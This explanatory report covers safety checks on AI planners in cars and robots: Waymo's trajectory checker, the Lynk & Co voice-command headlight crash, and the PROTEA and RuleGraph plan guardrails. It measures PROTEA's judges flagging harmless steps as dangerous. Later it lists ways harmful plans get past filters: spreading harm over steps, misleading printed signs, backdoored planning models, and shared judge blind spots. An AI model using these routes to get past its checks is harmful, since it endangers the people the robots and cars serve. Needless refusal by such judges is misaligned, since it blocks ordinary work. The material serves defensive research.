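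Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes their main planner, which is a learned model, and a separate onboard system that checks every trajectory it proposes. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model contributes information about unusual scenes. A decoder uses both to generate the trajectory. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lanes beside it may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

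The checker then compares the trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Because this check happens after planning, it can catch a dangerous path whether the mistake began in the vision-language model or elsewhere. The language model in this design has even less direct influence than the one in Nagoya, because it supplies information to a planner instead of selecting the manoeuvre.

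Waymo calls the checker independent, but also says that it is based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. It therefore differs from the legged-robot shield, whose rules come with a proof. The decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for checking them. If the checker relies on those signals to locate other road users, it could miss the same objects that the main model misses.

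Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. That figure is for the whole system, including its sensors, maps and testing, so it doesn't show how many crashes the checker prevents. Waymo doesn't say in either account how often the checker rejects a trajectory or what the car does after a rejection.

### Evidence for a safety case

Carmakers need more than a good average result to justify putting such a system on the road. The international standard ISO 26262 covers failures such as a broken computer. According to NVIDIA's autonomous-vehicle safety report, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as a camera system failing to detect a pedestrian. A slow reply from a working language model also belongs in this category. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and requires the AI's behaviour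 to match human values and intentions.

Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, built a safety argument around the hazard of delayed steering, which could occur because the model responds too slowly or doesn't do what the driver intends. For the first cause, they call for evidence about the computing hardware, the choice of model, and continuous testing and monitoring. For the second, they expect a carmaker to evaluate the model both in general and in the vehicle, and to add safeguards during operation. They conclude that current evidence on both causes is incomplete, and note that exploratory research generally leaves out the detail the standards require.

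The table applies some of these requirements to the two research systems.

| Evidence needed | Nagoya design | LLM-RCO |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of slow replies in moving traffic | None: the simulation paused | Total computing time counted in some tests, but the simulated clock excluded it |
| Performance when sensors fail | Not tested | Tested with objects that software had blacked out |
| Monitoring during operation | Feasibility test at each cycle | Condition verifier before each action |
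| Tests in a real vehicle | None | None |

Carmakers would normally trace a driving model from the collection of its training data to its final tests, but they can't do that with a closed model that another company trained for general use. Test results for one model also may not apply to its replacement. When a driver told Talk2Drive "The front vehicle is weird", GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed, while the other three models moved to the right lane.

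ISO/PAS 8800 suggests specifying values as one way to align a model, which in practice often means writing instructions in its prompt. A carmaker would need further evidence, because in the Nagoya results 7% of lane changes still needed correction with a safety instruction in place.

A small set of commands makes some of this evidence easier to collect. With only three commands, engineers could replace the language model with a test program that always chooses the most dangerous one and sends it several seconds late. If the controller still avoided collisions across a wide range of traffic, the argument that the car avoids collisions would depend much less on which language model the carmaker bought. The test would not show whether the car goes where the passenger wants.

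## A voice assistant turns off a car's headlights: Lynk & Co, February 2026

Many carmakers let drivers control parts of a car by voice, and a misunderstood request can cause a crash even if the software doesn't control the steering. On 25 February 2026, a man was driving a Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV, along an unlit motorway in Guangxi, in southern China, when he asked the car's voice assistant to turn off the reading lights. The headlights went out as well, and the car hit a guardrail.

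### What the company confirmed

Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, apologised on the social network Weibo the next day. World Journal's *駕駛喊「關閱讀燈」 領克語音系統竟滅大燈…撞車了* quotes his post, in which he confirmed that a voice command had wrongly turned off the headlights of a moving Z20. He also announced a software update. The quoted post doesn't mention a collision, the driver's exact words or his attempts to turn the lights back on. Those details come from the driver and his dashcam.

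吳 reports in *領克語音識別錯熄全車燈光 車主喚開竟答「仲未識喔」 官方回應* that the driver told the newspaper Dahe Daily his command was "Lynk, Lynk, turn off all reading lights". He then asked the system to turn the lights back on, but spoke too fast for it to recognise the request. In the video he calls the assistant several times, and it answers that it can't do that yet.

| Detail | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A voice command turned off the headlights of a moving Z20 | Mu's post |
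| The driver asked repeatedly for the lights, and the car hit a barrier | Dashcam video |
| He had asked for "all reading lights" to go off | The driver's account |
| Nobody was hurt | Press reports |

Accounts differ on when the crash happened. Internet Info Agency's *Lynk & Co Z20 Headlight Glitch Causes Crash; Emergency OTA Fix Deployed* (2026) puts it in the early hours of 25 February, as 吳 does, while Sing Tao Headline's *领克汽车致歉｜车主叫「关阅读灯」 语音助手误熄车头灯致撞车* (2026) puts it in the evening. Mu's post of 26 February refers to "last night", which fits the evening better. It was dark either way, so the difference doesn't change the explanation of the crash.

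Some reports also differ on what happened. According to Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026), a passenger gave the command by accident. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* says the car hit the median, but Ismail (2026) writes in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* that the barrier was on the right side of the road.

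### Whether the assistant used a language model

It is unknown whether a large language model interpreted the request. Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* identifies the car's software as LYNK Flyme Auto, but neither that report nor Mu's post explains how the software interprets speech. In Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, attributes the incident to voice recognition and control logic. That description would fit either a language model or an older program that looks for key words.

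The answer matters more to the engineers correcting the speech software than to anyone deciding what the assistant should control. Some component apparently interpreted "all reading lights" as "all lights", and other software carried out the command at motorway speed. The command was valid but wrong for the situation, like set_speed(50) beside a school. The command interface failed, whatever interpreted the speech. Even with a perfect interpreter, the danger would have remained, because a passenger could have asked the assistant to turn off the headlights.

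Gasgoo explains that a headlight switch used to close an electrical circuit, but central computers now operate the headlights, air conditioning and windows through code. Unless engineers restrict it, a voice assistant connected to those computers can in principle operate any of these functions. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the Z20 has this kind of centralised design and did not adequately separate the permissions for safety functions.

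### The update and a table of permissions

Mu announced that the headlights can now be turned off only by hand while the car is being driven. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the update covers every Z20 and installs automatically when the car is connected to the internet.

Under this rule, the headlights should stay on even if the assistant again misunderstands a driver who asks it to turn off the reading lights. Mu doesn't say in the post whether the company also corrected the misunderstanding.

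The rule is slightly weaker than a full interlock because it exempts the driver's hand. That exemption is reasonable, since a driver is much less likely to operate a headlight control by accident than an assistant is to mishear a sentence. A sensible set of permissions for voice commands would be:

| Voice command | Parked | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Headlights on | Allow | Allow |
| Headlights off | Allow if the request names the headlights | Refuse, and leave it to the hand control |

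Mu's post determines only the bottom right cell. The two rows differ because wrongly turning the headlights off is much more dangerous than wrongly turning them on. Turning them on unnecessarily uses a little electricity, but if the assistant turns them off on an unlit road at 30 metres per second, the car travels 90 metres in the next three seconds while the driver can barely see. Refusing "off" causes little inconvenience, because a driver who wants darkness can use the hand control or wait until the car is parked. "On" should mean the dipped beam, since a full beam could dazzle oncoming drivers.

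The two columns leave out a car that has stopped without being parked, for example in a queue on a dark road. A rule based only on speed would let the assistant turn off the car's lights, although drivers behind still need to see it. Sing Tao Headline reports that the Z20's rear lights also went out, but Mu's post mentions only the headlights. A rule that lets the assistant turn off any exterior lights only when the car is in Park would address both problems.

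### Getting the lights back

Blocking all voice control of the exterior lights while the car is moving would have kept the Z20's headlights on, but it would also prevent drivers from turning them on by voice. A driver might need to do so after leaving a brightly lit petrol station without headlights, or after a fault has turned them off.

In temporal logic, the rule against turning the lights off could be

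G ¬(driving ∧ voice_off),

where "driving" means that the car is in any gear except Park. A car whose headlights never come on also satisfies this formula. The designer therefore needs a second rule, for example that the headlights come on within one second whenever the driver asks for them. Without the time limit, no test could prove that the car had broken the rule, because the headlights might still come on later.

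The reports don't establish why the Z20's driver couldn't turn his lights back on by voice. If the assistant answered that it couldn't do that yet, it may have lacked the function or misheard the request. InsideEVs reports the answer as "operation could not be completed", which would suggest that the assistant understood him but the command failed. These faults would need different repairs. A driver who has just lost sight of the road is likely to speak quickly and unclearly, so a car shouldn't depend on speech to turn its lights back on.

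The alternative to a voice command is a control that the driver can find in the dark. World Journal reports complaints from owners that the Z20 has no physical headlight switch. They say a stalk operates the wipers and some of the lights, but the headlights are in a menu on the car's screen. If so, turning the headlights off "by hand" after the update means using that menu, and so does turning them on. Some owners told Gasgoo about a workaround: pulling and holding the full-beam lever. A driver who didn't already know about it would be unlikely to discover it in the seconds before a crash.

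Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) cites simulations by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing organisation, in which drivers took an average of 1.2 seconds to switch on the hazard lights with a button and 4.7 seconds with a touchscreen. If switching the headlights back on took as long, a car at 30 metres per second would travel 36 metres in the dark with a button and 141 metres with a touchscreen. A driver panicking without headlights could easily take longer to find the right menu.

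### Similar behaviour in other cars

After the crash, owners of other cars tried the same kind of request. World Journal describes a test by the owner of a Zeekr 007, from another brand in the same group as Lynk & Co. The car was stationary in Drive with its headlights in automatic mode. When the owner said "turn off the headlights", the assistant replied that this wasn't possible in the car's current state, but after "turn off all car lights", every light went out. Pushing the light stalk forward then had no effect, and the owner had to pull it back to get the full beam.

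| Car | What happened, or what the company allows |
|---|---|
| Zeekr 007 | Refused a request that named the headlights, but obeyed one for all lights |
| Deepal S05 | Obeyed a request to turn off all lights |
| XPeng | Allows it only through a shortcut that the owner has created |
| Tesla | Told the driver to park first |
| Xiaomi | Required the car to be in Park |

The entries for Deepal and XPeng come from Internet Info Agency's *Multiple Smart Car Brands Exposed for Voice-Activated Headlight Malfunction* (2026). These informal tests, mostly by owners, show that a refusal was technically possible, but not how often each car would behave the same way or whether another software version would behave differently. Owners of other Lynk & Co models also told Gasgoo that their cars refused to turn off the lights in Drive.

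Zeekr's case is the most informative because the company already had a rule. Its customer service told owners that voice commands could normally turn off the headlights only in Park. The software probably applied this rule only to requests that named the headlights, so the request for "all lights" bypassed it. A check in the software that operates the lamps would have covered both requests, regardless of their wording.

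Zeekr changed how its software handles vague requests. The software now turns off the exterior lights only if the car is in Park and the driver explicitly asks. The company also began reviewing other functions that affect driving safety across all its models. Deepal called its own case an isolated bug and said it had fixed the bug with a remote update.

### Recalls and rules

By 2 March, Lynk & Co had not issued a formal recall, according to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). Some experts argued that it should have, for transparency. A remote update fixes cars much faster than garage visits would, which matters when the fault can leave someone driving in the dark without headlights. But a company can do both, and a recall would also give owners an official record of the defect.

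The driver may also have a claim under Chinese law. Lei Wen, a lawyer in Guangdong, told Gasgoo that the driver could sue the manufacturer and the seller if a court considered the voice error and the lack of a physical emergency control a product defect. The company's liability could be lower if it had given him adequate instructions and warnings. A workaround that owners know only from one another would be poor evidence that it had done so.

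China's industry ministry had proposed new rules for physical controls before the crash. SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* (2026) dates the draft to 12 February, 13 days earlier. The draft revises GB 4094, the mandatory national standard for the symbols on vehicle controls. Carz (2026) reports that it would require the controls it covers to have a fixed position, be usable without looking, and keep their basic functions after a system crash or a loss of power.

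It is less clear whether the draft covers headlight switches. GoAuto's *China to mandate physical buttons* (2026) lists "lighting" among the functions, but its examples are indicators and hazard lights. The timetable is also uncertain. SESEC reports a proposed start on 1 January 2027, and new models would need the physical controls about a year later. In August 2026, Internet Info Agency still described the standard as a draft, now covering 19 functions and taking full effect in July 2027.

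A physical headlight switch would have given the Z20's driver a better chance of recovering, but it wouldn't have stopped the assistant from turning the headlights off. Preventing that requires a limit on what voice commands can do, and IGARR's *China* (2026) lists no such limit among the draft's main changes.

Later measures were more general. In July 2026 the ministry told major carmakers to look for safety risks in their products and to test new technology thoroughly before fitting it (National Bureau of Statistics, *工业和信息化部部署开展汽车产品安全风险隐患排查*, 2026). In the United States, the road-safety regulator NHTSA is seeking approval for research on how voice commands distract drivers. The research could help to show whether speaking is safer than searching a menu, but not which commands a car should refuse.

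### What separate tests would miss

A carmaker could test each voice command on its own and still miss this kind of failure. On the Zeekr, "turn off the headlights" would have passed a test in Drive, because the assistant refused, and "turn off all lights" would have passed in a parked car, where the lights are supposed to go out. The failure appeared only when the driver said "turn off all lights" in Drive.

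The order of commands matters too. "Turn on the headlights" may work in an ordinary test but fail right after a command that turns everything off. Suppose a car has five lighting requests and three states: parked, stopped in Drive and moving. Testing each request once in each state takes 15 tests. Testing every sequence of two requests in each state takes 75, and running those with the headlights in both automatic and manual mode takes 150. These tests don't cover different accents, fast speech or unexpected wording.

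Engineers also have to measure whether the lamps are on. In the Deepal incident, the assistant replied that the driver had to turn the lights off manually, although they had already gone out. A test that recorded only the reply would have counted this as a correct refusal. Shortcuts such as XPeng's are also hard to test, because the owner may invent the phrase long after the carmaker has finished testing.

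Bypassing the speech software and testing the limit directly would be more practical. A program could send every available lighting command in random order and in every state, while a sensor checked that the headlights never went out in Drive without a manual command. After each sequence, the program would send the command to turn on the headlights and measure how long they took to come on. As with the proposed test of the motorway controller, the result would not depend on which model interpreted the driver's words. Engineers would still need speech tests to check whether the assistant correctly interprets requests such as "turn off the reading lights".

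## Harmful plans made of permitted commands: PROTEA and context-aware checks

A household robot can safely put medication into a cardboard box or throw a cardboard box away, but if it does both in that order with the same box, someone loses their medication. A command grammar or a filter that judges each command separately approves both commands, because only the combination is harmful. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues more generally that safety depends on how a system behaves over time, not just on whether each output is acceptable when it appears.

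A designer could write a rule against throwing away containers that hold medication, and an automaton like Meta-Ctrl's could track what is in each container. But the designer would have to think of this case in advance, along with similar ones such as containers that hold keys, passports or hearing aids. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge, so that nobody has to list every danger beforehand.

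### How PROTEA checks each step

Altaweel's team, from Binghamton University in New York, presented PROTEA at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. PROTEA takes a finished plan from any planner and works through it:

1. Software removes objects that are irrelevant to the plan from the description of the scene.
2. A language model, acting as the judge, receives the next action, a list of valid actions, the current description of the scene and the actions so far. It answers whether the next action is malicious.
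3. If the answer is no, a second call to a language model predicts how the action will change the scene. Software stores the new description and moves on to the next action.
4. If the answer is yes, the robot stops and the planner has to produce a new plan under extra constraints.

The table follows a simplified version of the medication example.

| Action | Stored scene afterwards | Judged alone | Judged with the stored scene |
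|---|---|---|---|
| Put the medication in the box | Medication in the box | Harmless | Harmless |
| Switch on the coffee machine | Medication in the box, machine on | Harmless | Harmless |
| Put the box in the bin | Box and medication in the bin | Harmless | Harmful |

The last verdict depends on an accurate description. If the second call doesn't record that the medication is in the box, the judge is likely to approve the last step. Removing objects from the description can cause a similar error. Suppose a cat is asleep in the washing machine, and the plan is to close the door and switch the machine on. The plan doesn't mention the cat, so a filter that keeps only the objects in the plan would delete the cat from the scene.

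A language model predicts the result of each action, so software can check the whole plan before the robot moves. This is safer than checking during execution, which the paper also describes, because a robot that stops halfway may already have poured cleaning fluid into a cup and left it on the table.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

To test PROTEA, the researchers took 750 harmless plans from VirtualHome, one of the simulators in the Meta-Ctrl experiments, and inserted harmful behaviours into them. They wrote 91 of these behaviours, covering fires, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, lost items and poisoning. The harmful actions are consecutive in easy plans, separated by two to four harmless steps in medium plans, and separated by five or more in hard plans.

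Six language models from 2024 and 2025 acted as judges. For comparison, each also judged every plan in a single request containing the whole plan and the full scene. This simpler method found 51% to 96% of the harmful plans, depending on the model.

The paper reports precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge found. The table converts these into counts of plans per 1,000 harmful ones in the data for the three models with the highest recall.

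| Judge | Missed: whole plan at once | Missed: PROTEA | False alarms: whole plan at once | False alarms: PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 76 | 102 | 221 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 145 | 144 | 33 | 279 |
| Grok-3-mini | 45 | 54 | 73 | 427 |

With these models, PROTEA missed about as many harmful plans as the simpler method and raised two to nine times as many false alarms. The judges flagged approaching a bin, turning on a light after another had gone off, and throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. Altaweel and colleagues suggest that judging one action at a time leads these models to predict harm too early. This is probably because the judge receives the earlier steps but not the later ones. When a robot walks to the bin, the judge's input doesn't show that the robot is about to throw away an eggshell.

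PROTEA helped the other three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4, which had missed between 21% and 49% of harmful plans when they judged the whole plan at once. Removing irrelevant objects improved their recall by up to about 30% on medium and hard plans, and the full step-by-step method also improved it substantially. The researchers give no precision figures for PROTEA with these models, so part of the gain may come from flagging more plans overall, including safe ones.

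Lost items were the hardest category for all six models, and the one where tracking the scene helped most. Paper on a hot stove is dangerous in any home, but whether throwing a box in the bin does harm depends on what is inside and whether the owner still wants it.

False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in a real home than in these tests, because harmful plans would be much rarer. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 plans, ten of them harmful, and its judge catches 95% of the harmful plans but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The judge would raise about 500 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones, and many owners would turn it off.

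The team also had a robot arm on a wheeled base carry out a harmful version of a coffee-serving plan, which ended with medication in the bin. This confirms that a robot can execute such a plan, but the paper doesn't report how often PROTEA succeeds on physical robots. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that PROTEA is "reasonably accurate". That accurately describes the share of harmful plans it finds with the better judges, but not its false alarms.

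### Completing the safe part of a request

If a filter rejects the coffee plan outright, the medication is safe but nobody gets any coffee. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, published in October, present RuleGraph, a planner that tries to refuse only the harmful part of a request and complete the rest. It works as follows:

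1. Before any request arrives, a language model turns six general principles into rules for the objects in the scene. One such rule forbids touching a person while holding a knife.
2. The model splits the request into parts, and a judge decides whether each part is legitimate in the context of the whole request. If several harmless parts are dangerous together, the judge removes as few as possible to break the combination.
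3. The model writes a goal from the remaining parts. The judge checks whether achieving this goal would itself be harmful, and if so the robot refuses.
4. For each relevant rule, the model writes a separate plan to reach the goal. Ordinary code checks that the plan is physically possible, and the judge checks it against that one rule. The model can revise a failed plan, with up to seven attempts in total.
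5. The model combines the plans in pairs, and the judge checks each combined plan against the rules of both. This continues until one plan satisfies every rule.

In one example, a person asks a robot to tidy a living room, switch on the television and balance an open bottle on top of it. The judge rejects the part about the bottle. Three rules remain relevant, so the model writes three plans for tidying the room and switching on the television, then merges them into one. The planner has to explain how each plan avoids harm, but the judge never receives the explanation, so a persuasive one can't lead it to accept a dangerous plan.

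Taheri's team used two sets of requests. The first contains the 70 harmful tasks from the RoboGuard experiments, which the robot should refuse completely. For the second, the team wrote 97 long requests, most of which combine harmless tasks with one harmful task. The robot handles a mixed request correctly if it completes every harmless task and leaves out the harmful one. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the final plan caused the harm, followed by the percentage handled correctly.

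| Method | 70 harmful requests | 97 long requests |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.6 / 1.4 | 100 / 0 |
| One plan, checked and revised by a judge | 4.3 / 87.1 | 14.4 / 18.6 |
| RoboGuard | 5.7 / 82.9 | 9.3 / 16.5 |
| SafePlan, which screens the request and then checks the plan | 2.9 / 94.3 | 5.2 / 19.6 |
| RuleGraph | 0 / 98.6 | 0 / 83.5 |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 requests in a separate harmless set, so it did not block harmful plans simply by refusing everything. It still allowed no harmful plans when attackers received feedback on its internal decisions, whereas RoboGuard's rate rose to 10%. With samples of this size, RuleGraph's true rate of allowing harmful plans for the long requests could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. The tests covered written plans, so they don't show whether a robot would carry them out safely.

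Most of the improvement on mixed requests seems to come from splitting them into parts. When the researchers kept that step but checked a single plan against all the rules at once, the system still handled 67.0% of the long requests correctly. The graph added 16.5 percentage points and reduced the number of harmful plans from two to zero, though that reduction could be due to chance.

Taheri and colleagues argue that a later stage can catch a hazard that an earlier one misses, but the stages are not fully independent. Once the judge has approved part of a request, RuleGraph drops any rule that would make that part impossible. If the judge wrongly approves a harmful part, RuleGraph could drop the rule that would have blocked it. The check on the goal might still catch the mistake, although the same language model performs that check too.

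### Four ways past a filter

Harmful plans can get through a filter by several general routes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Route | Why the filter approves the plan | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm spread over several steps | Each step is acceptable alone | A record of what earlier steps changed |
| False information in the scene | The plan would be safe if the scene were as described | A separate sensor or another source of information |
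| A compromised model | The model may behave normally in every ordinary test | A judge that uses a different, trusted model, or ordinary code |
| A rule that omits the hazard | The plan satisfies the rule as written | A review of the rule, or a check on the plan's outcome |

An attacker can give a robot false information through its surroundings, without access to its software. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that misleading printed text succeeded in 81.8% of tests on a driving model and more than 87% of tests with a physical robot vehicle. The researchers propose filters that validate text in an image before the system responds to it. A judge that receives the same false description as the planner may miss the danger, as RoboGuard may when its map contains a false entry.

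The Binghamton group has also shown that a backdoor in a planning model can replace a harmless step with a dangerous one. A company that buys its model from a supplier may have no easy way to find the backdoor. Training data is another source of the problem, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), because developers often train robot models on demonstrations that come from many sources and may not have been vetted. PROTEA can catch a plan altered by a backdoor if its judge is a separate model that the company trusts. In RuleGraph's main tests, GPT-4o filled every role, so a backdoor in it could have affected both the planner and the judge.

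In Taheri's tests, RoboGuard's language model once wrote a formula that forbade switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not removing it from its socket. Another formula forbade turning an oven off when the danger was leaving it on. Every time RoboGuard approved a harmful plan in these tests, the cause was an incorrect formula.

### The case for several layers

No single check in the table covers all four routes, which is a good reason to combine several. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that robots need layered safeguards that take context into account. A robot can't refuse every movement that might hurt someone, the way a chatbot can refuse every request for bomb-making instructions. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the movement is the same whether the boiling water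 lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

According to Penn Engineering, the *Science Robotics* paper recommends three safeguards: explicit rules in the model's prompt, checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes safety information. The SafeHarness experiments showed that rules in a prompt need to be backed by checks, because agents repeated an instruction not to touch an obstacle and then hit it.

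*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a more detailed arrangement with two gates. A decision gate examines each plan and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An action gate then limits the motor commands, for example to prevent collisions. Separate monitoring software sends warnings to both gates, and no command can reach the motors without passing through both. Each gate covers a weakness in the other, since a collision filter has no information about whether it is appropriate to hand someone a knife, and a language model that could judge this is too slow to stop a moving arm.

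Their main example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot while it was holding the pan. Kim's team would instead convert the danger into a distance that the action gate can enforce, which is 1 metre from the child rather than the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision. The robot would keep that distance, slow down and put the pan somewhere farther away. The decision gate would intervene only if the action gate could not maintain the distance.

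The general idea has wide support. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), who surveyed attacks and defences for robots controlled by language models, also call for security that takes context into account. *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely*, which presents a safety system for a voice-controlled exoskeleton arm, concludes from earlier research that filtering decisions isn't enough to guarantee physical safety. But the position paper contains no experiments, and the hot pan example is hypothetical. RuleGraph's results are evidence that several checks on a plan can work better than one, although they don't come from a test of a complete system with both a decision gate and an action gate.

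### Delay, false alarms and shared blind spots

Every check by a language model takes time. PROTEA needs two calls for each action, so a plan with 20 actions needs 40. If each call took one second, the robot would wait 40 seconds. In RuleGraph, eight relevant rules can lead to up to 15 separate and combined plans. Writing and judging 15 plans takes at least 30 calls, or 210 if every plan takes seven attempts. Some of these calls could run at the same time, and identical plans merge early. Neither paper reports how long its system takes.

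A kitchen robot can wait before it starts tidying, but Li and colleagues warn that when milliseconds matter, a correct safety decision can arrive too late. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate could make the robot move more cautiously until the decision gate finishes. Such caution could also be dangerous on a motorway, so a car would have to finish its slow checks in advance, as with RoboGuard's formulas.

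False alarms also accumulate. If five independent checks each block 5% of harmless plans, together they block about 23%. Kim's team calls this stacked conservatism, and the hot-pan arrangement is meant to reduce it by letting the more precise gate handle the danger. PROTEA's false alarms suggest another remedy, in which software updates the scene after every step but calls the judge only before steps that change or move an object. Nobody has tested this approach. The judge would no longer flag a robot for walking towards a bin, but it would still flag the clean towels.

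Adding a checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the others. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of harmful plans. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful plans get past both. If the second judge misses half of the plans that the first misses, 5% do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models from different companies may share training data and design choices, which would make their errors more likely to coincide. PROTEA's tests are consistent with this, since models from five developers all had the most trouble with lost items.

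A distance check in ordinary code doesn't share a language model's blind spots, although it may use the same faulty sensor data. It doesn't protect the medication, because a robot can put a box in a bin without hitting anything. A robot with both of Kim's gates would therefore have only one useful layer against that hazard. As a simple addition, the robot could list what is in the container and ask the owner before throwing anything away. This would interrupt the owner more often and depend on an accurate record of the contents. It would also fail if the person answering were the one who wanted the medication gone.
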